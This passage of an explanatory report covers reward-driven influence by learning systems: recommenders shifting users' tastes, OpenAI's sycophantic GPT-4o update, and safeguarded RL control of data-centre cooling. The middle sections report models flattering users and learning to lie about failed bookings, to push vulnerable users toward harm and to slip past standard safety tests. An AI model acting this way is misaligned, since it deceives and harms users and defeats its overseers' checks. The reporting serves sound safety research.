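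Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning program exploits such effects. They call an incentive hidden if the program behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They began with a simple game in which a selfish action earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The agents were trained to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should always have chosen the selfish action, and with ordinary policy gradient training they did.

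Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward had not changed, but large populations often learned to give up points now for more later, because selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. Even without selection, Q-learning agents that ignored future rewards took the unselfish action 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Training an agent to ignore future rewards therefore does not guarantee that it will act that way.

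The next experiment simulated a news recommender. By design, showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. Most runs ended with a single type of reader.

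A company may create the same kind of selection without intending to. If it tests several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best metrics, it can favour one that changed its users, even if each was trained only to predict the next click.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's influence benefited whichever agent came next. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation. The simulation can't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers chose the rules for how their tastes and loyalty shifted.

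### Moving people toward predictable tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender that plans ahead changes users' tastes more than one that considers only their next choice. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more reward by moving users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders with PPO, the method RBC uses for Aiden.

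They then judged the recommended items in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by users' original tastes, and by the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
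| Plans ahead, reward includes all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but only because users had come to like what it showed them. Its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. When the reward included all three measures, users' tastes ended up much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

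A real company can't observe its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from past choices. They then trained a recommender entirely on users simulated by this network, using the broader reward. It scored a total of 15.5 on the three measures, compared with 3.4 for a recommender trained on engagement alone.

The remedy lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is a 30% drop, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The broader reward also discourages welcome changes, such as a user discovering jazz. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward changing users' tastes. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs on real platforms.

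### Evidence from real platforms

A large experiment on a short-video platform shows how a recommender can prolong the effect of a brief change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. For a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% compared with the other users, and their total use of the platform rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted several weeks after the campaign ended.

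Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It had rarely shown them celebrity videos, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign provided that data, and the recommender went on to show more of these videos. By this account, the recommender learned about an existing taste rather than creating a new one. The users still watched more at an hour when the platform wanted them to sleep. A short test that measured only the response to the reminders would have missed this lasting effect.

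Experiments on whether feeds change political attitudes have had mixed results. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but did not significantly change how polarized they were. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that showing X users more or fewer posts hostile to the other party for ten days changed their feelings about that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment tested whether an agent learns to change people because doing so increases its reward.

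YouTube's agent had only a limited incentive to change users' tastes. It counted rewards for at most ten hours, so a change in taste that took a month would have added nothing to its reward in training. An agent that counted rewards for a year would have a stronger incentive.

Outsiders find this hard to study because they need to know both what people watched and why the recommender showed it to them. *WatchLens* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers free software that records both together and lets researchers run their own video site, changing only the recommender. Such experiments can measure effects within a session, but measuring slow changes in taste would require keeping volunteers for months.

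### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

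OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

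To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings make up more than a third of the total, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

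Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

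By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

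In its second account, from May 2, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release procedure and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The update was an example of gated retraining rather than continuous learning. OpenAI trained and tested the model before releasing it, but the tests did not check for the fault. The company could withdraw the update within days because it still had the previous version. If the model had been learning continuously, there would have been no obvious point at which to test for the fault, and OpenAI might have struggled to decide which version to restore.

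### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' ratings can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

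The model learned harmful behaviour in all four situations they tested, within a few rounds of training:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a problem such as drug abuse | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To say that the booking succeeded |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
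| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's views |

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

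An example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose most users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate them 0.4 and 0.9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.792, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.116. Giving harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, and good advice to the rest, earns 0.802. The gain is only 0.01, but the reward includes no penalty for the harm.

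Ordinary tests would probably miss such a model. The model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful answers. In its private reasoning, the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading that reasoning would not reliably reveal the problem either.

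The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it led the model to manipulate users more subtly, by asking whether they really wanted to make the trip instead of lying about a failed booking.

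Williams and colleagues got similar results with larger models of another family, Gemma 2. They did not test real people, partly for ethical reasons, and simulated users may be easier to manipulate. But they cite a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. More recent evidence suggests that real users' ratings can reward harmful conversations. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who had analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reported that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

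OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would help with answers that please people today and disappoint them next week. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that planned ahead changed people most. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over many months could get more reward by making its users dependent on it, and those users might still say they were satisfied. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether the manipulation would get worse. A company that rewards satisfaction over a longer period should also use measures that do not depend on the user's approval, such as whether the booking exists.

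## Cooling systems run by learning agents

An agent that runs a cooling plant learns from electricity meters and thermometers, so it can't raise its reward by changing people's tastes, as a recommender or chatbot can. Its mistakes have physical consequences, because servers in a data centre that gets too hot may slow down, shut down or suffer damage. The best-known examples come from Google, which moved from computer-generated advice on cooling in 2016 to direct computer control in 2018.

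### From advice to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the first version, which Google built with its AI lab DeepMind. Neural networks learned from past sensor records how pump speeds, temperatures and other conditions affect a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computers

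Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break a limit. Staff carried out the recommendations by hand.

In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%. The overhead, which is all the energy the building uses beyond the computers, fell by only 15% because it also includes electrical losses. Suppose the PUE was 1.12, meaning that every 100 kWh of computing needed another 12 kWh of overhead. A 15% cut would reduce the overhead to 10.2 kWh and the building's total consumption by 1.6%.

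Operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next system, which sent its choices directly to the plant every five minutes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning. It may have been predictive control, which forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. But the two methods overlap. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a later trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, with an algorithm they call similar to the one in Google's data centres. The trial's algorithm also forecasts results and picks the best option, but it learns to forecast partly from its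 own actions and sometimes tries options with uncertain results to improve its forecasts. The trial took place at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

### Saving energy within limits

The trial's agent controlled chiller plants, which produce the cold water that cools a building's air. A chiller is a large refrigerator that moves heat from this water into a second loop, which releases the heat outdoors through a cooling tower. Simple local controllers hold each machine at a set point, a target such as 45°F for the water leaving a chiller. The agent chose the set points and turned some machines on and off.

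These choices affect one another. If the cooling tower works harder, the second loop gets colder and the chiller needs less power. In an invented example, an extra 10 kW for the tower saves 25 kW in the chiller, but a further 10 kW saves only 8 kW. The best setting depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and which machines are running. The ordinary controller, a set of fixed rules written by engineers, made this trade-off only coarsely.

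The agent observed 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 values. Its reward was the energy the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign. Luo and colleagues write the task as a constrained problem:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to x ≤ a ≤ y and c(s) ≤ u

E means the expected value. The first constraint keeps each action a between fixed bounds x and y, and the agent can always satisfy it because it chooses a. The second keeps a measured result c(s), such as the highest water temperature over the next few steps, below a limit u. The agent can only predict whether an action will satisfy the second constraint, because the result also depends on the weather and the people in the building. The agent had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on results.

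A simpler approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a limit is broken, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If letting the water get one degree too warm saves 20 kWh and the penalty is equivalent to 15 kWh, the agent will break the limit. A penalty equivalent to 25 kWh prevents this, but not on a day when the saving is 30 kWh. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent trained with penalties must enter enough unsafe states to learn to avoid them. It proposes instead making the smallest change to each unsafe action that would make it safe.

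Penalties can still work when the agent learns from old records. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a Chinese data centre whose cold aisles, the passages that supply air to the servers, had to stay below 25°C. For each sensor, the penalty was proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature. This is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. The penalty begins before the temperature reaches the limit, which gives the agent a reason to keep some distance from it.

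### The safeguards, one by one

Google's system discarded every action in which it had low confidence. The agent in the building trial did not reject an action just for being uncertain, but it left a wider safety margin below each limit when it was less sure of the result. It used ten neural networks with the same design but different starting weights, and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. For every prediction it calculated the average μ (mu) and the standard deviation σ (sigma). It kept an action only if μ + σ stayed within the limit for every constrained result. From the actions that remained, it normally chose the one with the lowest μ + σ for energy. In an invented example, the limit on water temperature is 45°F:

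| Option | Predicted power (μ ± σ) | Predicted highest temperature (μ ± σ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | Discarded, because 45.3 is above the limit |
| B | 310 ± 5 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | Chosen, with a cautious estimate of 315 kW |
| C | 305 ± 25 kW | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | Allowed, but its cautious estimate is 330 kW |

Disagreement among the networks is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. When they do, σ is small even though μ is wrong.

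Google's system therefore checked each action twice. The program in the cloud compared it with limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. The second check also protects the plant if the cloud program has a fault or its limits were entered wrongly. Google set the limits narrower than necessary at first, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen them later.

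The data centre's operator first let Zhan and colleagues' agent run 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. The researchers smoothed the agent's commands by averaging each with the previous four. If the agent raises its command for a fan from 60% to 80% of full speed and keeps it there, the fan speeds up by 4 percentage points every five minutes until it reaches 80%. Google also made the switch between controllers gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the machinery.

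The last safeguard is to fall back to the ordinary controller, much as Nasdaq's order timer falls back to a fixed wait. In the building trial, control returned automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time, and only a person at the building could switch it back on. This is sensible because switching the agent off unnecessarily wastes a little electricity, while a mistaken restart could cause an accident. Google's operators could leave AI control whenever they chose, and the system continuously monitored the constraints and its connection to the plant.

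### Exploring without overheating the building

Exploration can do harm here, as it can in a market, but a building's limits can keep that harm small. In the trial, the agent explored on 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day of control. It first removed every action predicted to break a limit, then chose at random among the rest, favouring those with a low μ − σ for energy. Option C in the table above has the lowest value, 280 kW, so the agent would be most likely to try it. If C turned out to use 285 kW, the agent would have found a better action than B.

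Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used a simpler method on the fans and water valves of a large data centre. Every 30 seconds, each setting changed by a small random amount within a range that past data showed to be safe. For example, a fan limited to 40–70% of full speed and to changes of 2 percentage points per step would need at least seven and a half minutes to cross its range, which leaves time to notice rising temperatures.

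Three hours of this exploration produced a better controller than a week of ordinary records, which contained 56 times as much data. Lazic and colleagues compared the controllers at similar server loads and water temperatures. Power and water cost 3% to 11% less under the controller that had explored than under the one trained on the records, and 15% to 24% less than under a third controller, which had always taken the action it estimated to be best while it was learning. Each controller ran for only about a day, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

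Other teams do not let their agents explore in a live data center. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) trains its agent on predictive models, because trial and error in a live center could overheat servers and shut them down.

Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far. They also wrote tests based on physics. One test changed a chiller's set point by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. The combined test score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. This was gated retraining if they applied the score to the daily versions as well as to new designs.

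### Comparing like with like

A cooling plant uses less energy in cool hours, whichever controller runs it. Suppose the ordinary controller uses 400 kW in cool hours and 800 kW in hot ones, while the agent uses 360 kW and 760 kW. The agent saves 10% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. But if 60% of the agent's hours are cool, and only 40% of the ordinary controller's, comparing their average power use gives a saving of 19%.

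Luo and colleagues dealt with this by switching between the two controllers every day for three months. They left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The savings are still quite uncertain because each controller ran for roughly 45 days per site. If energy use on comparable days varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the true saving behind a measured 9% could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The agent also saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines run near full capacity and the agent has few choices. The trial took place as the weather changed between warm and cool, so it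 may overstate the saving in a hot climate. But Trane had tuned the ordinary controllers before the trial, and the agent might have saved more against untuned ones.

Google's figures for direct control are harder to interpret. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. They compared the system with the data centres' past performance, so new equipment or a change in server load could account for part of the gain. They attribute the growth to more training data. Savings also grew during the building trial, but Luo and colleagues mention software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons besides the extra data.

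### What went wrong and what surprised the engineers

The worst problem in the building trial was that the early networks predicted nearly the same result for every action, which made them useless for choosing one. The ordinary controller had kept many set points constant, so the networks could predict energy use accurately from the weather and demand alone. The physics tests revealed this problem, but ordinary measures of accuracy did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related weakness in studies across the field, which report how well a model predicts but seldom how much energy it saves.

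To fix the problem, Luo and colleagues cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and used separate parts of the network for different predictions. They also trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, though the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much.

The limits also caused problems. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to write down every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade things the ordinary controller did routinely. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, at about the same rate. The engineers and Trane relaxed several limits during the trial.

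Luo and colleagues used fixed rules instead of the agent to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the agent predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

In one welcome surprise, Google's system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said that AI gets better over time, unlike rules.

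The agent in the building trial also learned to compensate for badly calibrated sensors. The water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but the thermometer inside one chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, and the pipe stayed at 45°F. This saved energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same set point would make the water 2 degrees too warm until the agent adjusted. The plant's data included sudden recalibrations, which is a good reason to keep checking results against a limit that the agent can't change.

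### Systems in 2025 and 2026

The building trial consisted of two experiments, but learning agents have since run cooling for longer periods. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent that has set the airflow at one of the company's data centre sites since 2021. Meta considered live learning too risky and trained the policy in a simulator based on the physics of the building. The simulator also lets the agent practise for rare weather and for new buildings that have no records yet. By Meta's account, the policy does not change while it controls the fans. In September 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other data centres and expected significant savings over the next couple of years.

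Zhan and colleagues ran their agent for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 in two rooms that served a large video site. It learned from 15 to 20 months of the ordinary controller's records, without a simulator. The agent mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power by 27%. The rooms never exceeded their temperature limit. On a test rig with 22 servers, two competing learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm. The system can be retrained on new data every few months.

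| System | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations | The same site with recommendations off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google's direct control | Past performance | 12%, later about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| Trial in two commercial facilities | Alternate days, matched for weather and demand | 9% and 13% of the chiller plant's energy |
| Meta's pilot | The previous airflow control | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |
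| Chinese data centre | Periods with similar server loads | 14% to 21% of the air-cooling units' energy |

These percentages can't be ranked, because they refer to different equipment and different comparisons. The 21% in the last row compares a day in November with a few hours in May. In that room, the air-cooling units' consumption fell by less than one percentage point, from about 4.3% to 3.4% of the servers' consumption. The 21% also leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. Zhan and colleagues checked that the water's temperature and the pump's speed stayed about the same, but these are only indirect signs of the chillers' energy use. Their comparison of two consecutive fortnights, in which the agent did better at every level of server load, is more convincing.

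Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) reports that data centres increasingly use AI for cooling. It warns that advertised savings may be a poor guide to what an operator would save in its own building, and notes that Google's 2016 figure is still the best-known benchmark. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial, due to start in July 2026, of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling. The two companies call it a proof of concept, and it may not use reinforcement learning.

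### Why a cooling plant is easier than a market

Engineers know much of the physics in advance. Two chillers use more energy than one when demand for cooling is low, and less when it is high. An engineer can turn this into a test that a new network must pass. Nobody knows a similarly dependable rule for how a share price will respond to an order next month.

A plant also changes slowly. Dirt reduces a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and the agent makes a decision only every five minutes. Local controls usually have time to react to a bad set point, whereas Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. The agent must still adapt, because equipment and sensors sometimes change suddenly and a single plant supplies fewer than 300 observations a day. But a plant's results are far less noisy than trading profits. In the examples used here, three months are enough to detect a 9% energy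 saving, while a daily trading edge of 0.05% takes more than six years.

Hot weather can make cooling harder, but the weather does not change in response to the agent's strategy. Traders in a financial market, by contrast, can learn to exploit an agent's habits.

A cooling plant can also return to a controller that has run it for years, though its electricity bill will be somewhat higher. By contrast, a trading firm that switches off its agent still owns whatever the agent bought. But switching controllers does not restore the cooling capacity lost when a chiller fails.
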